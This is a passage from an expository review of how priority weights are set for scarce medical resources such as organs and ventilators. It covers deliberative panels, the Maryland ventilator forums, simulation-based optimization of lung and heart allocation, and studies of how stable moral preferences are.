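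Mazurek and Calvo summarize a reply by Saaty and Luis Vargas, who argued that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. That may be true of choosing a car, but it is a poor reason to deny a patient a kidney when someone similar joins the waiting list. Their other answer, to divide each rating by the best one on that criterion instead of by the total, is more useful here because it keeps Sam ahead of Ivy with or without Max.

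The American scores also avoid the problem, because the network used AHP only to weight the criteria. Fixed rating scales determine each patient's points, so a new arrival can't change anyone else's score. Adding or removing a criterion can still cause a reversal if the designers recalculate the weights from inconsistent ratings. In the example with the misplaced slider, survival had nearly twice the weight of urgency, but if the designers drop efficiency and recalculate, urgency has twice the weight of survival. Rescaling the remaining weights in proportion would keep survival ahead of urgency, but it would also keep the error caused by the misplaced slider.

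## Deliberative panels and how their conclusions become weights

Participants in the lung exercise spent about 30 seconds on each question, whereas a deliberative panel gives people hours or days. Members learn how the treatment works, hear from people who disagree with them, and can change their minds. The panel usually produces recommendations with reasons, which someone still has to turn into numbers.

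Panels take several forms. In a citizens' jury, a small group of laypeople meets for several days, questions experts and reaches a conclusion. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, the Jefferson Center developed the method in the 1970s. A community forum is shorter, and organizers often repeat it in several places. In a Delphi panel, experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The choice of experts matters. In the Delphi study *Priorities Towards Fair Allocation of Ventilators During COVID-19 Pandemic*, the researchers approached people they already knew, and they acknowledge that their network is overrepresented.

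### From invitation to written report

*Adding epitope compatibility to deceased donor kidney allocation criteria* (Edwards, Bentley and colleagues, 2023) describes a panel that followed most of the usual steps. The panel considered whether Canada should give more priority to patients whose tissue closely matches the donor's at the molecular level. Closer matching could make transplanted kidneys last longer, but some patients would wait longer for one.

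The researchers mailed invitations to 35,000 randomly chosen households and also recruited through Twitter and word of mouth. Of the 239 people who replied, 91 were potentially eligible. The researchers invited 47, aiming for a mix of regions, ages, education and ethnic backgrounds, and 32 took part. Health professionals and anyone with a personal connection to kidney disease were excluded from the panel so that no member's experience would carry special authority, but patients gave evidence to it.

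Participants read a booklet that experts, policymakers and patients had checked. In the first of five two-hour online sessions, they heard from a transplant doctor, a bioethicist, an Indigenous elder and a patient. They then listed their hopes and concerns in small groups, and a facilitator helped the whole panel draft recommendations and vote on them. In the last session, officials from four organ donation organizations asked the panel to explain its recommendations. The published report gives the votes for and against each recommendation, the abstentions, and the reasons on each side.

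If a report on a panel doesn't give votes from before the discussion, readers can't tell what the discussion changed. *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* describes a Canadian jury on drugs for very rare diseases. The jurors rated and ranked four criteria both before and after two and a half days of hearings.

### The Maryland ventilator forums

*Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of these exercises on intensive care, a series of 15 half-day forums held in Maryland between May 2012 and May 2014. The 324 participants discussed who should get a ventilator if there were too few in a severe flu pandemic, and whether doctors should ever take a ventilator from one patient who needs it and give it to another.

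The researchers held eight forums for the public and seven for health and disaster workers, separating the groups because perceptions of expertise could have biased the discussion. They recruited through advertisements and community groups because they couldn't afford a random sample. *The Community Speaks* (Daugherty Biddison, 2014) described an earlier pilot in which location mattered because people from a wealthy suburb and an inner-city neighborhood reasoned largely from their experience of living in those places.

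At each forum, trained facilitators helped groups of five to nine people compare six principles. The groups could question a panel of experts, whom the researchers had told to give facts, not opinions. Participants then said how often each principle should guide decisions and which should come first.

| Principle | Use often or always (everyone) | Use first (public) | Use first (professionals) |
|---|---|---|---|
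| Most likely to survive the illness | 71.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Likely to live longest afterwards | 56.3% | 29.3% | 54.9% |
| Most useful to others in the pandemic | 48.1% | 19.3% | 12.7% |
| Has lived through the fewest stages of life | 29.5% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| First come, first served | 21.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Lottery | 4.2% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

The public was most likely to put surviving the illness first, while most professionals chose length of life. After adjusting for factors such as age and sex, Biddison and colleagues found that Black participants had about a third the odds of white participants of wanting to use length of life often or always, and 2.4 times the odds of wanting to use first come, first served that often. In the discussions, members of the public worried that emergency rules would repeat existing inequalities, such as those between insured and uninsured patients.

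When asked about moving ventilators between patients, 122 of the 245 people who answered both before and after the discussion changed their answer. By the end, 63% of all respondents thought it was sometimes right, 22% thought it never was and 15% were unsure. Support was 58% among the public and 79% among professionals. The paper doesn't report which way people moved, and it gives ratings of the six principles only from after the discussion. Readers therefore can't tell whether participants moved toward the experts' usual view that withdrawing a ventilator is ethically equivalent to withholding one.

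### How the forums led to a points system

In early 2015, two meetings of clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and communication specialists turned the findings into recommendations. *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) presents the resulting points system, and *Too Many Patients* (Biddison, Faden and colleagues, 2018) also describes the framework. A patient gets one to four points depending on the severity of organ failure, and three more if another illness makes death likely within a year. The patient with the fewest points gets the ventilator. Age group breaks ties, and chance decides any that remain.

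Several features of the system match what participants had said. It counts both kinds of survival, uses clinical measurements to limit doctors' bias, and gives each patient a minimum trial period before anyone can move the ventilator. It also ignores illnesses that shorten life less severely. According to the framework, poor people and people of color have more of these illnesses, partly because of worse access to care.

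The experts departed from the forums on other points. They left out usefulness to others, which almost half of participants wanted to use often or always. They preferred a lottery to first come, first served for breaking ties, though participants had rated the lottery lowest. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because someone can reject a lottery as the main method and still accept it for choosing between patients who are otherwise equal.

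The experts also chose the number of points. Organ failure and long-term survival can each change a patient's total by three points, so they have equal weight over these ranges. In one of the framework's sample cases, a 45-year-old with very severe organ failure gets four points, as does a 74-year-old with much milder organ failure but cancer likely to cause death within a year. The tie-break then favors the younger patient. The forums had covered the principles but not how to weigh organ failure against long-term survival. The document also gives the maximum total as five, although the points add up to seven. An auditor can catch this kind of error by scoring the most extreme patients.

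Later revisions moved the system further from the forums' conclusions. *Operational recommendations for scarce resource allocation in a public health crisis* (Ehmann, Zink and colleagues, 2020) describes how five health systems adapted it when Covid arrived. The health systems removed the age tie-break after legal advice and federal guidance that it could be discriminatory. A network of Maryland ethics committees, MHECN, later worked with disability and aging groups on another version, *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022). It gives the extra three points to patients who are likely to die before leaving the hospital, instead of to those likely to die within a year.

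The organ failure score already predicts death in the hospital, so the two parts now measure much the same thing. Long-term survival, which most professionals had put first, no longer counts. There were serious reasons for the change, including the risk that the old rule would disadvantage disabled and older people, but the forums' support for long-term survival can't justify the three points now that they no longer measure it.

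### What later panels agreed on

*Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (Kuylen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports on four online workshops that 22 Londoners attended in August and September 2020. The organizers presented four principles, two of which favored younger patients because older patients had already lived more of their lives. Participants rejected both throughout, but their views on other questions changed. Many at first saw equal treatment as the fairest approach but came to worry that first come, first served would favor people with better access to a hospital. Participants were suspicious of judgments about quality of life but gradually accepted them as a secondary factor.

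The organizers had also presented the idea of saving the most years of life. Participants distinguished this from saving the most lives, which they preferred. Some also proposed giving priority to vulnerable people, a principle that was not on the organizers' list and that a survey with fixed attributes would have missed.

For *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues (2024) brought together 47 people in Quebec and Ontario for a day of training and a half-day discussion. Most supported putting the chance of survival first. Many accepted a lottery as a last resort, but the group disagreed on whether pregnancy, vaccination or past discrimination should count. At first, participants tried to avoid the choice by asking for more health funding. One suggested leaving the decision to artificial intelligence to avoid bias, though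 its designers would still have to choose its objective.

The Canadian kidney panel supported adding tissue matching to the existing criteria by 30 votes to 0, with one abstention. It also agreed, by 29 to 0 with one abstention, that matching should have "high, but not absolute priority". Fewer members supported giving priority to patients in deteriorating health, where the vote was 20 to 5 with five abstentions. The panel split 11 to 12 on quality of life, with seven abstentions. Some members thought that experts should settle the details.

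### Three ways to get numbers from a panel

According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, a jury doesn't usually measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another, so researchers need to combine it with a method that does. The most direct way is for the panel to set the weights itself. Ehmann and colleagues' expert group did this by consensus for intensive care beds. In the 2022 version of the scoring system, a patient who is not yet in intensive care can get 40 points for needing treatment, 20 for needing monitoring, 30 for a high chance of leaving the hospital alive, and 10 for pregnancy. A low and a middling chance of survival differ by 15 points, so pregnancy makes up for two-thirds of that difference. MHECN warns that evidence for the scoring system is limited.

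Setting weights this way is quick, but the weights depend on a few people's judgment. It also requires more precision than lay panels may want to give. One member of the kidney panel suggested letting quality of life decide who gets about 10% of kidneys. Such a quota would have a different effect from giving quality of life 10% of the weight in allocating every kidney.

Alternatively, the panel can set limits and vetoes, and a survey can estimate the weights within those limits. A veto sets an attribute's weight to zero. "High, but not absolute priority" could mean that matching must have the largest weight, but less than 50%, so that the other attributes together can outweigh even the best match. The panel should confirm this reading, since "high" could also mean the second-largest weight.

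A panel can also review weights from an existing survey, after seeing the exchange rates they imply and how they would rank sample patients. This is a good way to find misunderstandings, but panel members who start from a proposed figure may stay close to it and may not think to ask about an attribute the survey left out.

Setting limits makes the best use of both methods. The kidney panel could agree on a general limit but not on the details, whereas a survey can measure how hundreds of people make trade-offs. A later review would still help check whether the designers translated the panel's words correctly.

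### Translating "nothing may override urgency"

Suppose a survey gives urgency 40% of the weight, survival 30%, waiting time 20% and distance 10%. Urgency has four evenly spaced levels, so moving up one level adds 13.3 points. Nadia is one level more urgent than Carl, but Carl's survival rating is 0.5 higher, which adds 15 points. They are equal on everything else, so Carl comes first. A panel objects that no trait may override urgency.

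This could mean at least four things. In the table, u is the weight on urgency, and the last column gives the value u must exceed if the other weights stay in the same proportions to one another.

| What the panel may mean | Constraint | Urgency must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| No single trait can outweigh the gap between the least and most urgent patients | Each other weight is less than u | 33% |
| All other traits together can't outweigh that gap | The other weights total less than u | 50% |
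| No single trait can outweigh one level of urgency | Each other weight is less than u/3 | 60% |
| All other traits together can't outweigh one level | The other weights total less than u/3 | 75% |

The survey's weights meet only the first condition. Weights of 76% for urgency, 12% for survival, 8% for waiting time and 4% for distance would meet the strictest one. The composite score would then work like a tiered system, because one level of urgency would be worth 25.3 points and the other three attributes together at most 24. Nadia would come before Carl even if he had the highest rating on every other attribute and she had the lowest.

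Under this strictest reading, urgency's weight u must be greater than 1/(1 + g), where g is the smallest difference in urgency ratings that the panel wants to protect. If a straight-line scale measures urgency in days over a year and every day counts, g is 1/365 and urgency needs more than 99.7% of the weight. The panel therefore has to say how large a difference in urgency must be to matter.

It also has to consider patients whose need is very urgent but who are unlikely to benefit. In London, even participants who wanted to prioritize the neediest accepted that doctors should not use scarce resources on treatment that was almost certain to fail. Designers can handle this by requiring a minimum chance of survival, separate from the weights.

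Once the panel has settled what its conclusion means, the analyst should refit the survey model with that conclusion as a constraint, because changing one weight can affect the best estimates of the others. If the constrained model predicts respondents' answers much worse than the original did, the panel and the respondents disagree, and the designers should report both sets of weights.

### Whether deliberation makes opinions more stable

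A panel can bring its members closer to agreement without making them more likely to give the same answers months later. The Maryland results show that many people's initial views on moving ventilators were not settled, but the researchers didn't report asking them again later. The Londoners still rejected age-based principles after three weeks of argument, which is some evidence that their view was stable, though they were still in the same group with the same organizers. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* (Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of a forum's 24 participants before and after three weekends of discussion. Such interviews can reveal why people think they changed their minds, but not whether another forum would have had the same effect.

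Discussion does not always produce agreement. In the focus groups described in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, no group could agree on which criteria to use. The kidney panel agreed most readily on general statements, so some of its consensus may come from vague wording.

Organizers can also influence the outcome through the wording of the question. The kidney panel's main question was how Canada could introduce tissue matching fairly, which assumes that it would do so. The near-unanimous vote in favor is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if the panel had been asked whether to introduce matching at all. Running a second panel with a differently worded question would help measure this effect.

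Confident speakers can sway a group too, and people may hesitate to vote against a visible majority. Separating professionals from the public, as in Maryland, removes one source of pressure. Private ballots before and after the discussion would reduce the pressure to vote with the majority and let the organizers see who changed their votes.

The panel's small size limits what its votes can show about public opinion. Even if 30 randomly chosen people all agreed, up to about 10% of the population could plausibly disagree, and a split of 11 to 12 is almost no evidence of which side has a majority in the country. The kidney panel was also far from random. Fewer than 1% of invitations led to a reply, and 72% of members were white, although kidney failure disproportionately affects several other groups.

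Larger and longer panels cost more. The kidney panel's organizers paid each participant C$50 per session, or up to C$8,000 for 32 people over five sessions, on top of mailing and staff costs. They chose five short sessions instead of the usual four days because they worried about people dropping out. Both sessions for drafting recommendations ran 30 to 40 minutes over, and four people had to leave before the vote on whether patients in seriously declining health could receive less closely matched kidneys.

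## Setting weights by the results a policy would produce

Designers who use surveys, ratings and panels mostly ask people which patients, or which patient traits, should count for more. They can instead ask which overall results people prefer, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or shorter journeys for donor organs. A computer then searches for the rule that comes closest to producing those results.

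### Asking about results or about patients

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that comparing patients confuses means with ends. Someone who chooses a sicker patient over one closer to the donor may want to prevent deaths, but whether a rule built on that choice does so depends on how many organs arrive, who else is waiting and which offers hospitals refuse. Nobody can work this out from descriptions of two patients. Participants in the kidney exchange study, for instance, could not have known that their choices would mainly affect pairs who were hard to match. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* similarly describes debating the weights directly as "mixing apples & oranges" and says that discussing target results should produce more useful opinions.

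The main reply is that people also care how a rule treats individuals, which totals can hide. Suppose two rules produce the same number of transplants, but one passes over past organ donors whenever another patient would live a day longer. Past donors are so rare that the total life years would hardly differ. Someone who believes the system owes past donors priority can't express that view by choosing between totals. OPTN's (2021) paper on the ethics of composite scores criticizes the hard boundaries in tiered systems, and that criticism would still apply if moving a boundary left every total unchanged.

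Designers can answer part of this objection by adding a result for each group, such as the transplant rate for past donors. This works if someone thinks of the group and it is large enough to measure. It doesn't address objections to how a rule reaches its totals. For example, a rule could raise the transplant rate in poor areas by choosing only the healthiest patients there. It therefore makes sense to use results to set the weights that change national totals, and to use patient comparisons to set the weights that reflect obligations to particular people. The lung committee did something close to this.

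### How the lung committee chose its weights

Committees used to simulate a few policies, look at the results, adjust the weights and try again. The kidney system that the United States adopted in 2014 took about a decade and more than 30 simulated options. For lungs, researchers at MIT and UNOS built a faster tool. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, and the longer paper on the same work describe how it worked:

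1. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of six weights at random.
2. They ran each set 20 times through a simulator that replayed two years of real arrivals from 2009 to 2011, with 3,326 lungs and 6,546 candidates.
3. They fitted simple formulas that predict 47 results, such as deaths and travel distance, directly from the weights. For sets of weights that they had held back, the formulas explained 96% of the variation on average.
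4. A computer used the formulas to search for the weights that best met a chosen target.

A typical search had the form

minimize deaths(w₁, …, w₆), subject to distance(w₁, …, w₆) ≤ 167 and child rate(w₁, …, w₆) ≥ 3.96

where 167 nautical miles was the median distance under the old rule and 3.96 was its yearly transplant rate for young children. Users could change the targets on a dashboard and see new weights within seconds. In one demonstration, they asked for the fewest deaths with a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles and no loss for young children. The predicted number of deaths, before and after transplant, fell from 1,077 to 932. But the weights gave nothing to past donors or hard-to-match patients, because the users had not set a target for either group.

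The committee saw the trade-off curves in March 2021. For the main curve, the researchers set a limit on median travel distance, found the weights that produced the fewest waiting-list deaths, and repeated this for many limits. They gave urgency and post-transplant survival equal weight, as the committee had asked, and did not let gaps between blood types or height groups grow. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2021), the weights on placement efficiency ran from 6% to 40%. The curve bent at about 10%, with deaths rising quickly at higher weights and lungs traveling much farther at lower weights for few additional survivors.

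The bend is a useful place to start a discussion. The slope of the curve shows how many deaths each additional mile of travel prevents, but someone still has to make the moral judgment of how many would justify that mile. A committee that cared little about flights and costs could reasonably have chosen a figure below 10%.

To find a weight for patients under 18 that would protect children whatever the other weights were, the researchers tested each level of it with the combination of other weights that was worst for children. Even then, a weight of about 10% kept young children's transplant rate at its existing level, and the rate stopped rising once the weight reached 15 to 20%. An earlier informal analysis at UNOS had suggested a weight of 30%. The table shows what the committee relied on for each of its final weights.

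| Attribute | Weight | Main basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Placement efficiency | 10% | Bend in the curve of deaths against distance |
| Under 18 | 20% | Children's transplant rate levels off |
| Candidate biology | 15% | A large weight on blood type widens gaps between blood types |
| Urgency and post-transplant survival | 25% each | Public exercise, and simulated deaths before and after transplant |
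| Past organ donation | 5% | The committee's own judgment |

### How far to trust the projections

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which runs simulations for the network, tested the proposal in simulations using data on patients from 2018 and 2019. Wey, Miller and colleagues (2021) reported the results to the committee that May in *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant*. The final round compared efficiency weights of 10%, 15% and 20%, with urgency weighted either the same as post-transplant survival or twice as much.

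Both teams projected fewer waiting-list deaths, but they differed on the size of the drop. The MIT and UNOS researchers projected a drop of about 20%, or 118 deaths over two years, while the registry projected 40%, or 175 deaths over two years. (Papalexopoulos and colleagues also mention a reduction of more than 100 deaths per year, which is probably a two-year figure.) In the first year of the new score, the rate at which patients died or were removed from the list for being too sick fell by 29%, according to OPTN (2024).

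The distance projections differed much more. At the bend in the researchers' curve, the median distance was about 175 nautical miles, 5% more than under the old rule. The committee chair's slides in the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) give the registry's figures as 195 nautical miles under the old rule and 353 under the new one, an increase of 81%. The projected share of lungs needing a flight still fell slightly, from 81.3% to 79.0%, probably because the distance scale gives its largest advantage to hospitals within driving range. The simulations used different patients, so their absolute figures aren't comparable, but someone who would accept 5% more travel might not accept 81%. The committee had both sets of figures before it made its proposal.

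A policy can also reduce total deaths without benefiting every group. In the registry's simulations, transplant rates rose considerably for children, rose modestly for adults under 50, and fell for candidates aged 65 or older.

All of these projections assume that hospitals will accept and refuse offers much as they did before. But hospitals may respond to a new rule by changing which offers they accept or how they treat waiting patients. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that optimizers need to allow for these incentives. The lung researchers concentrated on waiting-list deaths because survival after transplant depends partly on hospital expertise, which the data don't capture. This made the curves more reliable, but it gave the committee clearer evidence about waiting-list deaths than about survival after transplant,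 which was harder to predict.

### The unfinished kidney score

The network has since used the same approach for kidneys. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a long overdue improvement, because policymakers' analytical tools had advanced little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995.

Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, explains how the committee moved from weighting attributes to choosing weights by their results. It took its first weights from the rating exercise and had the registry simulate them. It then wrote a goal for each of its ten attributes, and the MIT researchers looked for weights that balanced the goals. For example, the committee wanted to equalize access for patients with different antibody levels and to shorten journeys, especially for kidneys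 with a short expected life.

Several of the goals were to keep a group's priority close to what it was under the existing policy. That limits disruption, but it also carries over the moral weights of a system the committee was trying to replace. The lung researchers' limits on gaps between groups had the same effect, because the researchers used the old rule's gaps as the standard. An auditor should ask where each target came from, as well as whether the rule meets it.

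In September 2023, the network's board added new goals, including fewer unused kidneys and fewer offers made out of order. The committee needed a simulator that could predict when hospitals would turn down a kidney. The registry tested nine versions, and the best one slightly underestimated how many kidneys would go unused. None could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend on ice. In January 2025, almost three years after the committee reviewed its rating exercise, the MIT researchers were preparing to restart their optimization. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) describes the committee's paper as an update, not a proposed policy change.

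### Learning preferences over results for hearts

For lungs and kidneys, committees chose the targets. Zilberstein and colleagues instead measured individuals' preferences over results, then optimized a heart policy for the average preference. One question asked participants to choose between two sets of yearly results. Compared with option A, option B raised the average gain per heart from 9.7 to 10.4 years and prevented 692 deaths on the waiting list, but 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged areas got a transplant. Participants could also answer "too close to call".

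The computer tries to find six weights, one for each result, in two phases:

1. It asks up to 30 adaptive questions and stops early if the remaining weights are close together. Each question compares two made-up options that would tie under weights near the middle of those that remain, and that differ where the computer knows least about the person's views.
2. If the weights are still too far apart, it turns to a list of millions of options. No option on the list beats another on every result, and each set of weights has its own favorite.
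3. The person ranks a small random sample from the list, two options at a time. The computer discards every option that the ranking shows can't be the favorite, and it repeats the process until only a few remain. The person's favorite among these reveals the weights.

The last step works because the researchers scale the options so that a person's favorite scores are always in the same ratio as their weights. With two results, the squares of the two scores must add up to 1. Someone whose weights are in the ratio 3 to 4 will then like scores of 0.6 and 0.8 best, because they give the highest total, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Swapping the scores gives 4.8.

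The first phase usually progresses quickly but can stall, while the second has a mathematical limit on the average number of questions it needs. The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40.

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a policy on records from January to March 2019. The policy adds a correction to each patient's predicted gain in life years. The correction comes from a neural network trained to imitate the best choices a computer could find with hindsight. The table compares the policy's simulated results for the rest of 2019 with those of the existing tiers and of a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

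| Result | Mean weight | Range | Existing tiers | Most years gained | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 5–22 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 50–100% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 40–100% | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 20–80% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
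| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 20–80% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles traveled per heart | 0.04 | 0–1,000 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best achievable value | | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The "best achievable value" is what a computer could reach if it knew in advance which donors and patients would arrive. These ratios, and therefore the size of the rise from 0.66 to 0.95, depend on where each scale begins. If the scale for life years started at zero instead of five, with each year worth the same as before, the existing tiers would score about 0.73, but the order of the policies would not change.

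### What 26 respondents can support

The study shows that people can complete this kind of exercise and that their answers are fairly predictable. Everyone who finished answered ten more random questions, and their fitted weights correctly predicted their answers 75.8% of the time, or 80% after leaving out the "too close to call" answers. Language models that also read participants' written explanations did no better. The test was small, with 13 people and 130 questions, and the best language model predicted only about four fewer answers correctly than the weights did.

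The average weights are much less reliable. Zilberstein and colleagues recruited through academic communities, and of the 26 people who finished, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the American Northeast. Another 22 people quit after an average of eight questions, and the study excluded them. If some of them quit because they objected to trading lives against miles, the averages miss that view. Even for people like those who finished, the margin of error is about 0.07 for the weight on life years and 0.08 for the weight on waiting-list survival, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance. The weight on hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few people cared a great deal about these patients and most cared little.

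Most of the projected improvement doesn't depend on these weights. The rule that only maximizes life years uses no survey answers and still reaches 0.92. Adding the other preferences raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points in disadvantaged areas and by 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients, and reduces life years by about 0.1 per heart. Many people who care about access would accept that tradeoff under quite different weights. Choosing between policies that differ more in access would require a larger and more representative sample.

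The gain in life years is a forecast. The policy favors patients with high predicted gains, and the simulator also uses predictions to score the policy. If the model overestimates how much some patients would gain, the policy will tend to select them, and its score will include years they may never live.

The second-largest weight also had almost no influence on the outcome. Participants considered survival rates from 50% to 100%, but every policy in the simulation produced a rate between 87.3% and 87.6%. Asking about a wide range lets designers reuse the weights if circumstances change, but participants may put much of their effort into judging differences that no available policy would produce. Designers could simulate some policies first and ask extra questions within the range those policies produce.

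### Why outcome weights and patient weights don't match

Weights on results and weights on patient traits can have similar names, such as "survival" or "distance", but they are different quantities. Suppose that stakeholders give 100% of the weight to total life years gained and none to urgency. Two patients are waiting for the same type of heart. Ann will die within a month without a transplant and would gain four years from one. Bo can wait one month longer and would gain ten years.

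| Hearts arrive | Ann first | Bo first | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 4 + 10 = 14 years | 10 years, and Ann dies | Urgency first |
| Every three months | 4 years, and Bo dies | 10 years, and Ann dies | Years gained first |

Suppose the hospital ranks patients by a composite score, with weight w on urgency and 1 − w on years gained. Ann's urgency rating is 1 and Bo's is 0. Years gained are scaled so that ten years counts as 1, which gives Ann 0.4 and Bo 1. Ann ranks first if w + 0.4(1 − w) > 1 − w, which simplifies to w > 37.5%. If hearts arrive every month, the stakeholders' goal requires a weight on urgency above 37.5%, although they gave it none. If hearts arrive every three months, the weight must be below 37.5%.

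The 0.04 weight that the heart study's participants gave to miles therefore doesn't show that they would reject the lung score's original 10% weight for placement efficiency. Their weight applies to a change in the average journey, while the lung score's weight helps decide which patient gets an offer. To check a scoring rule against outcome weights, an auditor has to simulate the rule and its alternatives, then value the results with those weights, so the comparison depends on how accurate the simulator is.

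## Testing whether the answers are stable and fit a weighted sum

A computer can fit weights to any set of answers, even if the person would choose differently next week or didn't decide by adding up points. Designers can check for unstable answers by repeating some questions and letting people say that they can't decide. They also need to check whether a weighted sum is a suitable model of what people believe.

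### Asking the same question again

Most surveys of moral preferences question each person only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, brought online participants back for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions about pairs of kidney patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the attributes shuffled to make them harder to recognize. The researchers analyzed answers from 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second.

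When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people also agreed with themselves, giving the same answer about 99% of the time. On the three disputed pairs in the second study, the average participant departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. The figure was 10% for the one pair in the first study that divided people as much. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range, 10 to 18%.)

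Two surveys would disagree more often than these percentages suggest, because a person can give the unusual answer in either one. For the least stable pair, the published averages imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time. Only five of the 52 people were consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs. On the disputed pairs, they took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they went against their usual answer and 9 to 10 seconds when they followed it. Their answers were also less stable when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). The number of differences between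 the patients seemed to matter less, since people gave the same answer 99% of the time on one pair that differed on all five attributes.

A changed answer could be a random error or a real change of mind. To look for changes of mind, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two logistic models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, compared with 78% for models of different people. Sixty answers can't determine a model exactly, so the researchers also fitted models to answers generated from a fixed set of rules, and these agreed on 89% of pairs. They took the gap between 83% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But random errors by a person with constant weights would also lower agreement below 89%.

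Keswani and colleagues' study of 404 people has better evidence of real change. It repeated six pairs twice in every session, and participants changed 6 to 20% of their answers, more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. Agreement between a person's models from different sessions also fell as the time between sessions grew. Random errors alone would lower agreement equally whatever the gap, so some people's views probably shifted. Some participants came to rely on fewer attributes, which could reflect a considered view or boredom.

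Designers can copy this layout by repeating a few hard pairs within a session and again a week or two later. Suppose answers to the same pair differ 12% of the time within a session and 20% across sessions. The 12% is a rough measure of noise, and the extra eight points suggest that people changed their minds. It would then make sense to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, because averaging an old view with a new one can produce a weight the person never held.

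### Letting people decline to choose

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave two groups the same 15 questions about who should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while the other, of 62, could also answer "flip a coin".

| Answer | Forced to choose | Coin allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The more popular patient | 751 (83%) | 581 (62%) |
| The less popular patient | 149 (17%) | 74 (8%) |
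| Flip a coin | – | 275 (30%) |

Analysts often discard undecided answers or count each one as half a vote for each patient. Here, discarding them gives the less popular patient 11% of the vote and splitting them gives 23%, compared with 17% in the group that had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. Many of these people seem to have had a slight preference that they didn't think should decide who gets a kidney.

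The researchers give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A composite score also forces a choice, because even the smallest difference in points decides who comes first. Designers who find this pattern could round the ratings, or set a minimum lead below which chance or waiting time decides.

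In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues tried to work out why people flip the coin. In their simplest model, people do so when the two patients seem nearly equal. If patient A leads by D, the probability of a coin flip is

P(coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^D + e^−D)

where λ measures how readily the person resorts to the coin. With λ = 0.5, the person flips it 45% of the time when the patients are level and 18% of the time when A leads by 2. In other models, people flip the coin when both patients have strong claims, when both have weak ones, or when neither is better on every attribute.

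No single model fitted everyone. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the near-equality model predicted best for 29, the strong-claims model for 22 and an ordinary logit model for five. A neural network did best for 30, but it doesn't explain their choices. The researchers had only 20 answers for fitting each person's model, so they can't say with much confidence why any individual was undecided. The attribute weights were similar across the models and in both groups, which suggests that forcing people to choose doesn't always distort the weights badly.

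### When a person's own priorities conflict

People can be undecided because nothing important separates two patients or because there are strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call the first state indifference and the second conflict. They distinguish the two in their model by adding up the reasons for each patient separately.

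Suppose a respondent gives a weight of 0.5 each to life years gained and dependents. In one pair, patient A is ahead by 0.8 on life years and patient B by 0.7 on dependents, so A's total is 0.40 and B's is 0.35. In another pair, A is ahead by 0.1 on life years and nothing else differs, so the totals are 0.05 and zero. A leads by 0.05 in both pairs, so a logit model treats them the same. Flanigan and Si's model treats the first as conflict, because the stakes are high and almost evenly balanced, and the second as indifference, because little is at stake. Few people would object to a coin toss in the second pair, but in the first the respondent might think that either choice does someone a serious wrong.

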